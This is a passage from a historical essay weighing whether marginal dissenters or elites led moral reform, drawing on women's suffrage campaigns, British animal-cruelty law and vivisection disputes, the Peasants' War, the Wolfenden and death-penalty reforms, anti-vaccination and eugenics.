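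The Spectator's *The Women's Protest Against Women's Suffrage* praised the Appeal for its strength of judgment, and predicted that suffragists would cite this as proof that women were fit to vote. Supporters of the vote quickly gathered over 2,000 names for a reply. The Women's Suffrage Journal, a campaign paper, listed among them the heads of Girton and Newnham, the women's colleges at Cambridge, along with doctors, poor-law officials and more than 180 women artisans. The two lists of signatories show that well-educated women were on both sides, and that the suffragists had looked for support well outside educated circles. They don't show what most women thought, because the organisers of both lists chose whom to approach.

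### The cotton workers

The largest organised demand from working women came from the Lancashire cotton mills. On 1 May 1900 suffragists launched a petition in Blackburn that only women who worked in the mills could sign. The signers objected that lacking a vote lowered their position at home and left the regulation of their factory work to men who were "often their rivals as well as their fellow workers" (Philobiblon's *Notes from One Hand Tied Behind Us*, quoting Jill Liddington and Jill Norris's history of the campaign). A wealthy suffragist could have sympathised with this complaint, but she probably would not have thought of it first.

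The petition had 29,359 signatures by the spring of 1901. Selina Cooper, a cotton worker from Nelson, collected more than 800 of them. She belonged to a union whose members were mostly women and whose officers were men, according to Pendle Radicals, and she read medical books so she could advise workers who could not afford a doctor. Independent Labour Publications' *Voting Behaviour* (2018) describes how Cooper and fourteen other cotton workers took the petition to Parliament. When this achieved little, she helped form a committee of textile workers in 1903 to press for the vote.

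*Histoire des suffragistes radicales* (Liddington and Norris, 2018), a French edition of their book, reports that tens of thousands of textile workers supported the campaign and that most historians had neglected them. The cotton workers did not build the campaign alone. Eva Gore-Booth, an Anglo-Irish landowner's daughter, and Esther Roper, a university graduate, organised the petition. They found women who already had a grievance and gave them a way to state it to Parliament. The mill workers contributed to two stages of reform, because they noticed a harm that the better-off petitioners of 1866 had not had to live with and did much to spread the demand for the vote.

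### The militants

Emmeline Pankhurst founded the Women's Social and Political Union (WSPU) in Manchester in 1903. Its members, whom newspapers called suffragettes, concluded from decades of failed petitions that Parliament would not listen to people who had no votes. Many campaigners who kept within the law also lost faith in petitions. A writer in their newspaper, *Common Cause*, compared the right to petition to the right to use a disconnected telephone.

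The suffragettes at first kept petitioning, but insisted on delivering the petitions in person. They cited the Bill of Rights of 1689, which protected petitions to the monarch. In June 1909 the police arrested Pankhurst as she tried to reach the prime minister, Herbert Asquith. The courts agreed that she had a right to petition but held that nobody had to receive her. The same month Marion Wallace-Dunlop tried to stencil the relevant clause of the Bill of Rights. The police arrested her, and she became the first suffragette to go on hunger strike. By 1912 members were breaking windows and attacking letterboxes.

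Some of the militants were highly educated. Lucienne Boyce (2026) describes Agnes Olive Beamish, who became a suffragist in 1905 when she realised that she would never be the political equal of her four brothers. Beamish studied mathematics and economics at Girton, took part in raids on letterboxes in 1912, and was in police custody the next spring. Gore-Booth objected to such tactics and complained of "educated and upper class women who kick, shriek, bite and spit".

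Law-abiding suffragists instead tried to put pressure on politicians through male voters. At the general election of January 1910, their volunteers stood outside polling stations and asked male voters to sign a petition. They collected about 300,000 signatures in 290 constituencies. The petitions that reached the Commons carried the names of 4 percent of the electorate, although 41 percent of voters signed in Reigate and 38 percent in Barnsley. The national figure is a minimum for male support, because volunteers missed many polling stations and police in Manchester kept them at a distance. One canvasser in south London blamed the militants for making "countless enemies to the cause". Historians still disagree about whether militancy helped or hindered.

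### Curzon, Cromer and Wright

The organised opposition had strong ties to the empire. In 1910 a men's and a women's anti-suffrage society merged to form the National League for Opposing Woman Suffrage. Its first president, Lord Cromer, had controlled Egypt for Britain for over twenty years, and his successor, Lord Curzon, had been viceroy of India. Curzon argued that most women did not want the vote, that they lacked the training and temperament to use it well, and that a government dependent on women's votes would look weak to foreign powers and to Britain's Indian subjects.

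The physician Almroth Wright, who had developed a typhoid vaccine, made an especially harsh case against votes for women in *The Unexpurgated Case Against Woman Suffrage* (1913). He thought that laws ultimately rest on physical force. If women's votes decided an election, he argued, the losing side would know that the winners might be unable to enforce their will, and would have reason to defy them. He acknowledged that infirm old men could vote too, but replied that people found it offensive when such men decided a close election. He also believed that women judged by feeling and accepted as true whatever they found agreeable.

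Suffragists often said that a badly paid woman worker knew best where the shoe pinched. Wright replied that nobody would show a sick woman a shelf of medicines and tell her to choose her own, and that the worker needed the best intellect available, applied to the whole social problem. The comparison has some force, since a patient can feel pain without knowing the cure. But a doctor still has to ask the patient where it hurts, and a patient can change doctors. The cotton workers had also told Parliament that some of the men regulating their work were their competitors, which is a reason to doubt the remedies such men propose, even if they are clever.

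Parliament gave the vote in 1918 to most women over 30 and nearly all men over 21. The anti-suffrage article *Let Women Say!* (The Nineteenth Century, 1918) urged the House of Lords to deal "courageously" with the suffrage clauses. Curzon, by then leader of the Lords, still thought the change was a mistake, but he warned the peers against a conflict with the Commons and abstained. Women received the vote on the same terms as men in 1928.

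### What later experience tested

Several of the opponents' claims were predictions, and evidence about one was available well before Wright published. In New Zealand in 1893, Kate Sheppard and the Women's Christian Temperance Union presented a petition with nearly 32,000 signatures, from almost a quarter of the colony's adult European women. Parliament enfranchised women that September. The bill passed the upper house by 20 votes to 18 because two opponents of women's suffrage switched sides in anger at the premier's attempts to defeat it. Those two votes are an example of progress in Buchanan and Powell's weaker sense.

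Wright predicted that women would seldom vote because they had little interest in public affairs. At the New Zealand election of November 1893, about four-fifths of registered women voted, a higher rate than among registered men. Wright accused women of setting aside inconvenient facts, but he did the same. He knew that women voted in New Zealand and Australia, yet dismissed their share in government there as "sufficiently unreal to be endurable".

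Curzon's forecast about force also proved wrong in Britain. Women made up more than half of the electorate after 1928, and losing parties went on accepting election results. That electorate chose the Parliament under which Britain fought the Second World War. The empire did fall apart within a few decades, as he had feared, but two world wars and the independence movements explain that far better than women's votes do.

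It is harder to say whether most British women wanted the vote before they had it, because nobody asked them systematically. The 2.8 million signatures on Victorian petitions include those of men and repeat signatures collected over the years, and critics at the time accused agents of forging names. Karslake and Curzon may therefore have been right that active supporters were a minority, though Mill had explained why silence was weak evidence of contentment. The high turnout in New Zealand shows only that women there used the vote once they had it. Election results also could not refute some of Ward's claims, such as her view that equality would obscure women's "true dignity", because they concern how women ought to live.

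### The Swiss vote of 1959

In most countries the legislature decided whether women could vote, but Switzerland had to change its constitution, which required the approval of the existing voters, all of them men. The government and parliament proposed votes for women in national elections, and in February 1959 the men rejected the proposal by about two to one. Only three cantons, all French-speaking, voted in favour. In a second referendum in 1971, the men approved the change by about two to one. The men of Appenzell Innerrhoden, a small rural canton, kept women out of cantonal votes until the federal court overruled them in 1990.

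In Switzerland, senior officeholders accepted the reform before the public did. The farmers and factory workers who rejected it were not an elite, but they were a ruling group relative to women because only men could vote. Like the Quaker craftsmen who were slow to free their slaves, they were men of modest means defending an advantage over people with even less power.

### Whom the suffragists left out

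Suffrage leaders also overlooked or accepted the exclusion of some women. The petitioners of 1866 accepted a property qualification that left out most poor women. Mill told the Commons that all women should have the vote when all men had it, but he did not propose this at the time. British campaigners later split over whether to support bills that excluded married women. Some of these compromises were tactical, since a small demand might pass where a large one would not, but the women they excluded had little say in them.

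At the 1848 women's rights convention in Seneca Falls, New York, the American campaigner Elizabeth Cady Stanton proposed a resolution demanding the vote for women. Some of her allies thought it too radical, but Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery ten years earlier, spoke for it and helped it pass. After the Civil War, Stanton opposed the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbade states to deny the vote because of race but still allowed them to deny it because of sex. She objected that it left women out, but she also appealed to contempt for Black men and immigrants, asking why ignorant men should make laws for educated women. Later in life she argued for an educational test for voters.

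Douglass broke with her at a meeting in 1869 over the amendment, which he defended although it would not give Black women the vote. He said that Black people needed the vote more urgently, because mobs were dragging them from their homes and hanging them from lamp posts. Someone in the audience asked whether this was also true of Black women. Douglass agreed, but said it happened to them because they were Black, not because they were women.

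## Who spoke up for animals, and was it the poor against the rich?

Animals cannot sign petitions or publish their reasons, so people have had to object for them. This makes cruelty to animals an awkward case for Anderson's claim that moral correction has to come from below. In Britain, correction often came from above. Gentlemen passed the first laws, and the people they took to court were mostly carters, drovers and cab drivers.

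### Early objectors

Thomas Tryon started out as the sort of person Anderson has in mind. Born in a Gloucestershire village in 1634, he spun wool as a child, had no formal education, and taught himself to read and write in his spare time while working as a shepherd. At eighteen he left for London without telling his parents and became a hatter's apprentice. His book *The Way to Health* (1683) urged readers to give up meat, both for their health and because he thought it cruel to kill animals. He also wrote about slavery, and one of his pamphlets was a complaint by the birds to their Creator. By the time he found readers, he was a prosperous tradesman. One of those readers was the young Benjamin Franklin, who gave up meat for a time. Benjamin Lay, whose book Franklin later printed, refused to eat meat at all.

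Humphry Primatt, a Church of England clergyman with Cambridge degrees, published *A Dissertation on the Duty of Mercy and Sin of Cruelty to Brute Animals* in 1776. He argued that pain is an evil to any person or animal that feels it. Just as a white man had no right to tyrannise over a black man because of his colour, he argued, a human being had no right to torment an animal because it lacked human reason. When James Granger, another clergyman, preached against cruelty to animals in Oxfordshire in 1772, his listeners thought that talk of dogs and horses degraded the pulpit, and some thought he was going mad.

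Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, was the son of a wealthy attorney and had trained as a lawyer. In a footnote to a book published in 1789, he also reasoned from slavery. He wrote that the French had already seen that black skin was no reason to leave a person at the mercy of a tormentor, and that people might one day see that the number of an animal's legs was no reason either. He did not think that reason or speech could justify the difference in treatment, since a grown horse or dog has more of both than a newborn baby. He thought the question to ask was "Can they suffer?" Yet Bentham did not go as far as Tryon, who had no schooling, had gone a century earlier. Bentham accepted killing animals for food because he thought death at human hands was usually quicker than death in nature.

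None of the three needed an animal to explain what was wrong, because anyone in a London street could see a horse flinch. Primatt and Bentham added the argument that this evidence counted whether or not the animal could reason about its treatment.

### Bull-baiting and the pleasures of the poor

In bull-baiting, people tied a bull to a stake and set dogs on it. Sir William Pulteney introduced a bill to ban the sport in 1800, and the Commons rejected it by two votes. George Canning, a future prime minister, claimed baiting inspired courage and elevated the mind. According to *The Independent*, *The Times* welcomed the result and said it was tyranny for a law to interfere with how a man spent his leisure.

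The most persistent opponent of such bills was William Windham. He came from an old Norfolk landowning family, went to Eton and Oxford, and opposed parliamentary reform throughout his career, according to the memoir in *Select Speeches of the Right Honourable William Windham* (1836). Opposing a second baiting bill in 1802, he defended the sport as part of the old English character. He also valued it as protection against revolution, arguing that French ideas had made least progress among "the labouring and illiterate part of the people". He cited Robert Bloomfield, a shoemaker turned celebrated poet, as a warning. Windham praised the poems but doubted whether it was wise to encourage literary ambition in men bred to a useful trade.

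Bloomfield, a tailor's son, read the speech in the newspapers. In *Letter 88* of his published correspondence, he told his brother that he disliked the doctrine of "keeping them in their dirt". A former workmate had loved bull-baiting, but Bloomfield wrote that neither this man nor Windham would ever make it his own pleasure. Yet he also saw some truth in Windham's comparison of baiting with hunting, and suspected that the dogs enjoyed it. He guessed that William Wilberforce, the antislavery campaigner who supported the bill, had caused more pain to hired coach horses than dogs ever caused a bull. The letter is one man's opinion, but it shows that Windham did not speak for all the working people whose amusements he defended.

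In 1809 Lord Erskine, a former Lord Chancellor, persuaded the House of Lords to pass a wider bill against "malicious and wanton cruelty", meant mainly to protect horses and cattle. Windham opposed it in the Commons in a speech printed in Hansard. He accepted that people have a duty to consider the pains and pleasures of animals, and even that morality might be defined as a rational desire to promote general happiness. But he thought no law could enforce this duty, any more than it could enforce gratitude or charity. He argued that cruelty was a matter of degree, so a man could not know whether he had committed the crime until a magistrate punished him for it. He also expected the law to attract informers, who could enjoy power over others while making a "parade of virtue".

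Windham then turned to class. He described a traveller in a hurry who tells the boy driving his hired horses that he will pay him nothing if they arrive late. The boy whips the horses, and the bill would punish him while the traveller sat comfortably in his carriage. Windham said fashionable ladies deplored coachmen who whipped their horses but would never dismiss one who was good at bringing up their carriage first after a party. The bill also did not cover hunting, shooting or fishing. Windham imagined a newspaper that listed poor men jailed for cruelty in one column and, in another, celebrated a ten-hour fox chase in which three horses died. He proposed renaming the measure a bill for "harrassing and oppressing certain classes among the lower orders".

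The lawyer Samuel Romilly replied that juries already judged whether a master had been too cruel to an apprentice, and could do the same for a horse. He described a man tried in 1798 for beating a horse that died with its tongue almost torn out. The court acquitted the man because nobody could prove he meant to injure the horse's owner. Wilberforce complained that opponents called a narrow bill too narrow and would have called a general one too broad. Members voted by 40 to 27 to consider the bill in detail, but late that night no more than eighteen were present, and the House had to adjourn. The bill failed at the committee stage, partly because of Windham's arguments.

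Windham was right that the bill was partial. Sir Charles Bunbury, who moved it in the Commons, was a famous owner of racehorses. But Windham did not want to extend the law to hunting, and said he would be sorry to see field sports disappear. He used the unfairness to the poor as a reason to protect no animals at all. He also observed that animals could do little to "make known their own injuries", and concluded that a law might provoke their owners to treat them worse in secret. But if animals can do so little to report abuse, that is at least as good a reason to give witnesses a law they can use.

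### Martin's Act

Richard Martin, a Galway landowner educated at Harrow and Cambridge, succeeded where Erskine had failed. In 1821 MPs laughed so loudly at a proposal to add asses to his bill that the reporter could not hear the speaker. The Commons passed the bill, but the Lords did not. A new version, often called the world's first animal welfare law, became law in July 1822. It let magistrates fine anyone between ten shillings and five pounds for wantonly and cruelly beating or ill-treating a horse, cow, sheep or similar animal. The historian Harriet Ritvo notes in *For better or worse?* that clergymen and London magistrates backed Martin's proposals, and that many ordinary citizens signed petitions for them.

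Courts could look at an injured animal even though it could not testify. One early defendant was a London street trader who had beaten his donkey. Someone brought the donkey into court, and a popular song described it opening its jaws as though to plead its case. In another case in 1849, according to Readly (2024), people in the courtroom cried "shame" when they saw the dog that a greengrocer named Tempest Fletcher had wounded, and the magistrate fined him 40 shillings.

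Martin next tried to ban bull-baiting and dog-fighting, which the 1822 Act had not clearly covered. In May 1823 Henry Brougham, a leading reformer and opponent of slavery, objected on Windham's grounds that the bill would stop the sports of the poor and spare the equally cruel sports of the rich. Martin replied that this was like refusing to rescue anyone from a shipwreck because not everyone could be rescued. William Smith gave a better answer, arguing that a huntsman would gladly avoid the animal's pain if he could, while people who watched a baiting took more pleasure the more the animal suffered. The Commons voted 47 to 18 against letting Martin introduce the bill, according to Hansard.

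Smith's distinction is reasonable as a point about the spectators' character, and he did think that baiting made Englishmen brutal, but it has no bearing on what the fox suffers. By Bentham's test, the two sports should be treated alike unless one causes less suffering, which Smith did not try to show.

Members of Parliament repeated the class objection for years. Hansard records one protesting in 1824 that a partial law would open the door to "great injustice", and another in 1828 who thought it harsh to take baiting from labourers while the game laws reserved hunting for the rich. In an 1826 debate, also in Hansard, a supporter of reform suggested instead that gentlemen who wanted to leave the poor their brutal sports were moved by "contempt for the lower class", as if such people could not be expected to enjoy anything better. Bloomfield had made much the same complaint in 1802. In 1835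 Parliament banned baiting and cockfighting, in an act promoted by the Quaker member Joseph Pease, but left hunting legal.

### The Society and Lewis Gompertz

The law of 1822 depended on someone bringing offenders to court. In June 1824 Martin, Wilberforce and about twenty other men met at a London coffee house and founded the Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (SPCA). They were mostly clergymen, lawyers, journalists and members of Parliament. The chairman hoped to give the lower orders enough moral feeling that they would "think and act like those of a superior class". Arthur Broome, a clergyman who became the first secretary, guaranteed the Society's debts and went to a debtors' prison in 1826 when it could not pay them. The Society became the RSPCA in 1840, when Queen Victoria granted it the title "Royal".

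Lewis Gompertz, another founding member, came from a Jewish family of London diamond merchants. In *Moral Inquiries on the Situation of Man and of Brutes* (1824) he argued that it was wrong to kill animals or use them for human purposes. He avoided animal products himself. The book also discussed the treatment of women and the poor, and the treadmills that prisons made inmates work on. He became the Society's honorary secretary in 1828.

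By 1833 Gompertz, the Society's most thoroughgoing advocate for animals, had left. Some accounts attribute his departure to the Society's adoption of an explicitly Christian constitution, which a Jew could hardly accept, and others to members' objections to his vegetarian views. He helped to found the Animals' Friend Society, which admitted people of any religion, but it closed in the late 1840s.

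Gompertz was a marginal dissenter inside a reform movement, as Lay had been among the Quakers. He was well off and educated, but he did not share the religion of the men who ran the Society. Those men had objected to an accepted practice despite ridicule, yet they had little tolerance for someone who objected to more of it. People still dispute whether he was right to oppose all use of animals, so he is not a clear example of a vindicated dissenter.

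### Whom the Society took to court

The Society hired inspectors and grew into a national prosecuting body. The legal scholar Anderson (2016), not the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, reports that it had 120 inspectors in the 1890s and brought 71,657 prosecutions that decade.

Most of the accused were working men, according to Ritvo. The Society's annual reports described a carter in Shadwell who lit a fire under a horse that could not pull its load uphill, and a Wolverhampton drover who beat pigs whose hoofs were coming off. Inspectors also occasionally prosecuted wealthy patrons of bull-runs, in which crowds chased a bull through the streets. These cases embarrassed the Society but gave it an answer to accusations of class bias.

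Historians explain the pattern in different ways. Brian Harrison's 1973 study of the Society remains influential. Hughes and Lawson (2011), in *RSPCA and the criminology of social control*, summarise his view that it wanted moral and religious progress, especially in "the pleasures and livelihood of the very poor", and worked closely with the authorities. Ritvo offers a more practical explanation, that inspectors and the public saw cruelty more easily in the street than elsewhere. Both explanations have some merit. Visibility explains why the Society prosecuted so many cab drivers, but not why objections to horse racing and fox hunting attracted so little attention, since people did both in full view. Hunting was legal, and the Society relied on the support of the class that hunted.

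Some resistance to reform also came from the top of society. In 1883 the Commons passed a ban on shooting pigeons for sport, but the Lords rejected it, as the reformer Henry Salt complained in *Cruel Sports*.

Hilda Kean's history of animal rights in Britain describes a wider movement than the Society's committee. Conor Gearty's review (1998) praises the book for covering the social and political changes behind the growing concern for animals. Chicago Reference's summary of the book emphasises that this concern was closely aligned with the campaigns of feminists, radicals and socialists. Women raised money for the Society, reported cruelty and testified in court, though at first its committee did not welcome them as members. Working-class children joined societies whose members pledged to be kind to animals, although many boys held back because they liked collecting birds' eggs. *The Animal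 Rights Struggle*, a historical sociology of Britain and France, adds another kind of conflict, between elites who disagreed about how people in authority should behave. The debates of 1809 and 1823 fit that description well, since rich men on both sides argued about what to do with the poor.

### The brown dog of Battersea

Experiments on live animals, or vivisection, set reformers against a highly educated profession. In 1874 the Society prosecuted a French physiologist, Eugene Magnan, and three English doctors over an experiment on a dog at a British Medical Association meeting, and lost. Its secretary then asked a royal commission to recommend a ban on all painful experiments. According to Ritvo, the commissioners gave the scientists' views more weight, and the Cruelty to Animals Act of 1876 allowed experiments under licence.

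In February 1903 William Bayliss, a physiologist at University College London, gave a demonstration on a brown terrier in front of about sixty medical students. Two Swedish women, Lizzy Lind af Hageby and Leisa Schartau, were also watching. They had enrolled at the London School of Medicine for Women to learn about vivisection so that they could oppose it. They wrote in their diary that the dog struggled and that they noticed no sign of an anaesthetic. Stephen Coleridge, a barrister and son of a Lord Chief Justice, repeated the accusation in public on behalf of the National Anti-Vivisection Society, and Bayliss sued him.

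Bayliss told the court that morphine and a mixture of alcohol, chloroform and ether had kept the dog unconscious, and that its movements were involuntary. His colleague Ernest Starling admitted that he had operated on the same animal two months earlier. The law restricted such repeated use, but Starling said he had wanted to avoid killing a second dog. The jury found for Bayliss and awarded him £2,000.

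The scientists also had a strong case for the value of their work. The year before, Bayliss and Starling had experimented on anaesthetised dogs and discovered secretin, a chemical that travels in the blood and makes the pancreas release its juices. The discovery led Starling to develop the idea of a hormone. In 1921 researchers in Toronto used dogs to isolate insulin, which soon saved people who would otherwise have died of diabetes. These results don't prove that it is right to use dogs, but anyone who wanted to stop the experiments had to be willing to give up such benefits, a choice that opponents of bull-baiting had never faced.

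In 1906 campaigners put up a fountain topped with a bronze dog as a memorial to the terrier. It stood in Battersea, a working-class London borough with a radical council and a hospital that refused to employ vivisectors. The inscription accused University College of having "done to death" the animal. Medical students regarded this as a slander on teachers whom a jury had cleared. They attacked the statue in November 1907, and on 10 December about a thousand of them marched through central London and fought the police. When some tried to reach the statue, local people drove them off. The council and the police disagreed about who should pay to guard it.

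Students also broke up women's suffrage meetings because they associated the suffragists with the statue. Many suffragists did support it, including Charlotte Despard, who lived and worked among the poor in Battersea. Others did not, and Elizabeth Garrett Anderson, a suffragist and pioneering woman doctor, defended animal experiments. Some historians think that working people identified with the dog, since medical schools could dissect the unclaimed bodies of people who died in workhouses. If so, Battersea's residents had more reason than wealthier Londoners to distrust the doctors, though that does not make them better judges of whether the dog was conscious.

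The affair therefore fit the pattern of the poor against the rich better than the earlier campaigns had, but its leaders were not poor. Coleridge was a judge's son, and Lind af Hageby came from a distinguished Swedish family. Battersea's voters also did not stay loyal to the statue. In 1909 they elected a more conservative council, whose workmen removed it one night in March 1910, guarded by 120 police officers.

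A second royal commission reported in 1912 that animal experiments should remain legal, with closer supervision, and the act of 1876 stayed in force until 1987. British law still permits such experiments. Most people now agree with Tryon (a former shepherd), Primatt (a parish clergyman) and Bentham (a rich man's son) that wanton cruelty is wrong. In 1907 people of every class were on both sides of the harder question of whether human benefit can justify an animal's pain, and they still are.

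## How often were the dissenters wrong and the elites right?

People remember Thomas Tryon and Benjamin Lay largely because later generations accepted some of what they said. Lodowicke Muggleton, a London tailor of Tryon's time, came from a similar background and was just as stubborn. He believed that God had made him one of the last two prophets and that he could damn people by passing sentence on them. In 1677 a court put him in the pillory for blasphemy. Hardly anyone cites him when arguing that marginal dissenters see what elites miss.

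An invented example shows how large this selection effect could be. A society produces 1,000 fringe moral causes, of which 20 are right. Historians remember 18 of those 20, because they won, and 50 of the 980 wrong ones, because those were violent or colourful. Someone who reads the histories learns of 68 causes, of which 18, or 26 percent, are right, while the true rate among all 1,000 is 2 percent.

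People can also forget correct dissenters whom the authorities crushed, which lowers the share of remembered dissenters who were right. Suppose that 60 of the 1,000 causes were right, but the authorities suppressed 42 of them so thoroughly that no record survived. Historians would again know of 18 right causes and 50 wrong ones, although the true rate would be 6 percent. Nobody could tell from the histories alone which society had produced them.

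### The Twelve Articles

In the spring of 1525, peasants across southern Germany rose against their lords. Sebastian Lotzer, a journeyman furrier and lay preacher in Memmingen, condensed more than three hundred village complaints into a short list of demands, the Twelve Articles. Printers issued it twenty-five times within weeks, according to the introduction to Lotzer's *Grievances and Demands*.

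In the third article, the peasants complained that lords held them as property, although Christ had redeemed everyone, "the lowly as well as the great". They promised to obey their "elected and regular authorities" in all proper things, but they expected the lords to release them from serfdom unless somebody could show from the gospel that they were serfs. In the last article they offered to withdraw any demand that proved to be against Scripture. The Germantown Quakers made a similar request 163 years later.

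Unlike the Quaker meetings, Martin Luther did answer the peasants. His break with the pope had encouraged them to argue from the Bible. Christian History Institute's *They wanted God to save his own* explains that he found the Articles moderate as secular demands but completely wrong as religion, because he thought the freedom Christ brought was inward. He also pointed out that Abraham had owned slaves. At first he blamed the lords for provoking the trouble, but as the revolt spread he compared the rebels to mad dogs and urged the princes to kill them. The princes' armies crushed the rising, and estimates of the dead run as high as 100,000.

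Luther was one of the most learned readers of the Bible in Germany and may well have understood Saint Paul better than Lotzer did. He was still wrong about serfdom by any standard that condemns slavery.

Bavaria, which had taken over Memmingen by then, abolished serfdom in 1808 under a reforming minister. If the Articles had not survived, abolition there might look like the work of enlightened officials who noticed a wrong that the peasants had put up with. Lotzer had a printing press, but earlier rebels did not. The English rebels of 1381 also demanded an end to serfdom, and most of what historians know about their reasons comes from chroniclers who despised them.

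### Reforms that began near the top

Even allowing for lost dissenters, elites sometimes moved first. In the early 1950s sexual acts between men were crimes in Britain, even in private. In 1954 the government appointed a committee under John Wolfenden, a university vice-chancellor, to review the laws on homosexuality and prostitution. Its members included judges, politicians, professors and psychiatrists (Tye, *Live and Let Live*). In 1957 the committee recommended that private acts between consenting men no longer be crimes.

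Most of the committee still did not approve of homosexuality. According to Weeks's *Wolfenden and beyond*, they thought the criminal law should keep public order and protect the weak, but should not impose a moral view on private life, however distasteful they and most of the population found it. The government shelved the proposal. In 1958 Berlin and others argued in a letter to *The Times*, *Homosexual Acts*, that the law no longer represented either Christian or liberal opinion, but in 1960 the Commons voted against reform by 213 to 99.

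Most of the public supported reform by the time Parliament did. Field's *Religious attitudes to homosexuality (2424)* records that National Opinion Polls (NOP) interviewed 1,042 adults face to face in October 1965. The National Archives' *Sexual Offences Act* (2017) reports that 63 percent disagreed that private homosexual acts should be criminal, although 93 percent thought that homosexuals needed medical or psychiatric treatment. According to Hansard, a member told the Commons in February 1966 that a Gallup poll had also found 63 percent in favour of change. That month, 61 percent of the members who voted on the bill backed it, by 164 to 107. The Wolfenden committee was probably ahead of the public in 1957, but Parliament was not when it passed the reform in 1967.

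The Wolfenden Committee was also probably not the first to notice the wrong. Men who had lived in fear of arrest already knew about it, but they could not campaign openly without risking prosecution, so the Homosexual Law Reform Society, founded in 1958, relied heavily on heterosexual allies. The committee did hear from three openly homosexual men, including Peter Wildeblood, a journalist who had gone to prison in 1954. The National Archives notes that all three came from a similar class and educational background, and that some people suspect the committee chose them to make its recommendations easier to accept.

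The abolition of hanging is a clearer case of elites acting ahead of the public. In 1965 Parliament suspended the death penalty for murder for five years, after a long campaign by the Labour backbencher Sydney Silverman. In an NOP poll the previous December, 67 percent of people wanted to keep hanging permanently and 26 percent wanted to abolish it. In 1966, during the suspension, NOP found that 82 percent still favoured bringing hanging back, according to AMSR's *Is support for capital punishment growing*, which surveys sixty years of British polls.

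In December 1969 the Commons nonetheless voted by 343 to 185 to make abolition permanent. James Callaghan, the home secretary, said that Parliament sometimes had to "act in advance of public opinion and give a lead", as Time's *Sacking the Hangman* reported. He also argued that the country had executed only about two people a year before 1965, too few to make much difference to law and order. Lord Gardiner, the Lord Chancellor, told the House of Lords that fallible people should not choose a punishment they could not reverse. A recent example was Timothy Evans, whom the state had hanged in 1950 for killing his baby daughter. The police later discovered that his neighbour, John Christie, was a serial killer, and Evans received a pardon in 1966.

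Public support for the death penalty in Britain fell, but slowly. In 1986, 74 percent of people told the British Social Attitudes survey that death was the most appropriate sentence for some crimes. The Conversation's *Support for the death penalty drops to lowest recorded level in Britain* reports a later fall to 48 percent, the first reading below half. YouGov's *Capital punishment* (2014) found 45 percent for bringing the death penalty back for murder and 39 percent against. In January 2025, after a teenager received a prison sentence for murdering three girls in Southport, a YouGov poll found 57 percent support for executing terrorists.

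Many British people still think hanging is just for some murders, and anyone who does will regard the 1969 vote as an elite mistake. The vote shows elites being right only to people who are prepared to defend abolition. Even then, some of the credit belongs to people who were not born to influence, such as Silverman, the son of a poor Jewish draper in Liverpool, who had gone to prison as a conscientious objector during the First World War.

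### Popular causes that were wrong

In 1778 Parliament relaxed some of the laws that penalised Catholics. Two years later tens of thousands of Protestants marched on Parliament with a huge petition to restore the laws. The protest grew into a week of rioting in which crowds burned Catholic chapels and houses, and soldiers killed several hundred people. Many of the protesters were tradesmen and labourers, but their leader, Lord George Gordon, was a duke's son. They used mass petitioning, which abolitionists and suffragists later made respectable, to try to take rights away from Catholics.

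The Victorian movement against vaccination came closer to the pattern of poor against rich. Smallpox killed or scarred many children, and in 1853 Parliament made vaccination compulsory for infants in England and Wales. Later laws let magistrates fine parents repeatedly. Poor fathers who could not pay might lose their furniture or go to prison. Working people made up much of the movement, and tens of thousands protested in Leicester in 1885.

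Some of the anti-vaccination campaigners' complaints were sound. Doctors often took vaccine from the blister on one child's arm to use on the next, which occasionally passed on syphilis. Leicester relied on finding and isolating people with smallpox instead of mass vaccination, and had few deaths when the disease returned in the 1890s. But many campaigners falsely claimed that vaccination did not protect anyone. In Gloucester, where many parents had stopped vaccinating their children, an epidemic in 1895 and 1896 killed more than 400 people, most of them children. Vaccination, combined with tracing and isolating cases, eventually wiped out smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared gone in 1980.

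The anti-vaccination movement's moral claim, that the state should not force a medical procedure on a child against the parents' wishes, has lasted better than its claims about the disease. In 1898 Parliament let parents opt out if they could convince magistrates that they had a conscientious objection. Governments still disagree about compulsory vaccination, and some people on both sides are certain that vaccines work. The campaigners may therefore have been right to resent the fines even though they were badly wrong about the disease.

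### Eugenics

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, was one of the best-known opponents of vaccination. He had left school at fourteen and distrusted medical authority. The same distrust helped him judge eugenics correctly. Near the end of his life he dismissed eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children, as the meddling of an arrogant scientific priesthood.

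Eugenics was largely a movement of educated people. Francis Galton coined the word in 1883. Leading biologists, doctors and economists supported it, and American universities taught it. In 1907 Indiana passed the first law allowing compulsory sterilisation of people officials judged unfit, and around thirty other states followed.

Virginia's law reached the Supreme Court in the case of Carrie Buck, a poor young woman whose foster parents had sent her to a state institution after she became pregnant. She later said that their nephew had raped her. Officials claimed that she, her mother and her baby were feeble-minded. In 1927 the court voted eight to one to uphold the order to sterilise her. Oliver Wendell Holmes, one of the most admired judges in American history, wrote the opinion. Later investigators found that Buck and her daughter had both done adequately at school. Doctors sterilised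 more than 60,000 Americans under such laws.

The people who resisted eugenics were not all marginal. The one dissenting judge, Pierce Butler, was a Catholic, and in 1930 the pope condemned compulsory sterilisation. In Britain many Labour politicians suspected that eugenicists were aiming at the working class. The Commons rejected a sterilisation bill in 1931 by 167 to 89, and Britain never passed one. The victims had the least say, because most were poor and officials could treat any objection to the operation as further evidence that they were unfit to judge.

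Eugenics is strong evidence against the idea that education protects people from moral error. Eugenicists greatly exaggerated how much poverty and crime are inherited, a scientific mistake that better geneticists might have avoided. But even accurate predictions about inheritance would not have settled whether the state was entitled to sterilize Carrie Buck against her will.

### Are elites more tolerant?

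Surveys largely avoid the problem of relying on remembered cases, because researchers choose whom to ask before they know who will turn out to be right. In the summer of 1954, when many Americans feared Communist subversion, the sociologist Samuel Stouffer directed interviews with about 5,000 members of the public and 1,500 community leaders. His chapter *Are Civic Leaders More Tolerant Than Other People* compared 14 kinds of leader with the residents of their cities, which had populations of 10,000 to 150,000, and with the country as a whole.

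The leaders were more tolerant than ordinary people. About twice as many of them would have allowed a speech against religion, and the ratio was similar for a speech by an admitted Communist, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Civil Liberties Upheld More by Community*. Riesman, in *Orbits of Tolerance, Interviewers, and Elites*, thought education made the most striking difference, even after allowing for age, income and region. But Stouffer's leaders were not all rich or highly educated, and they included local union presidents and commanders of the American Legion, a veterans' organisation.

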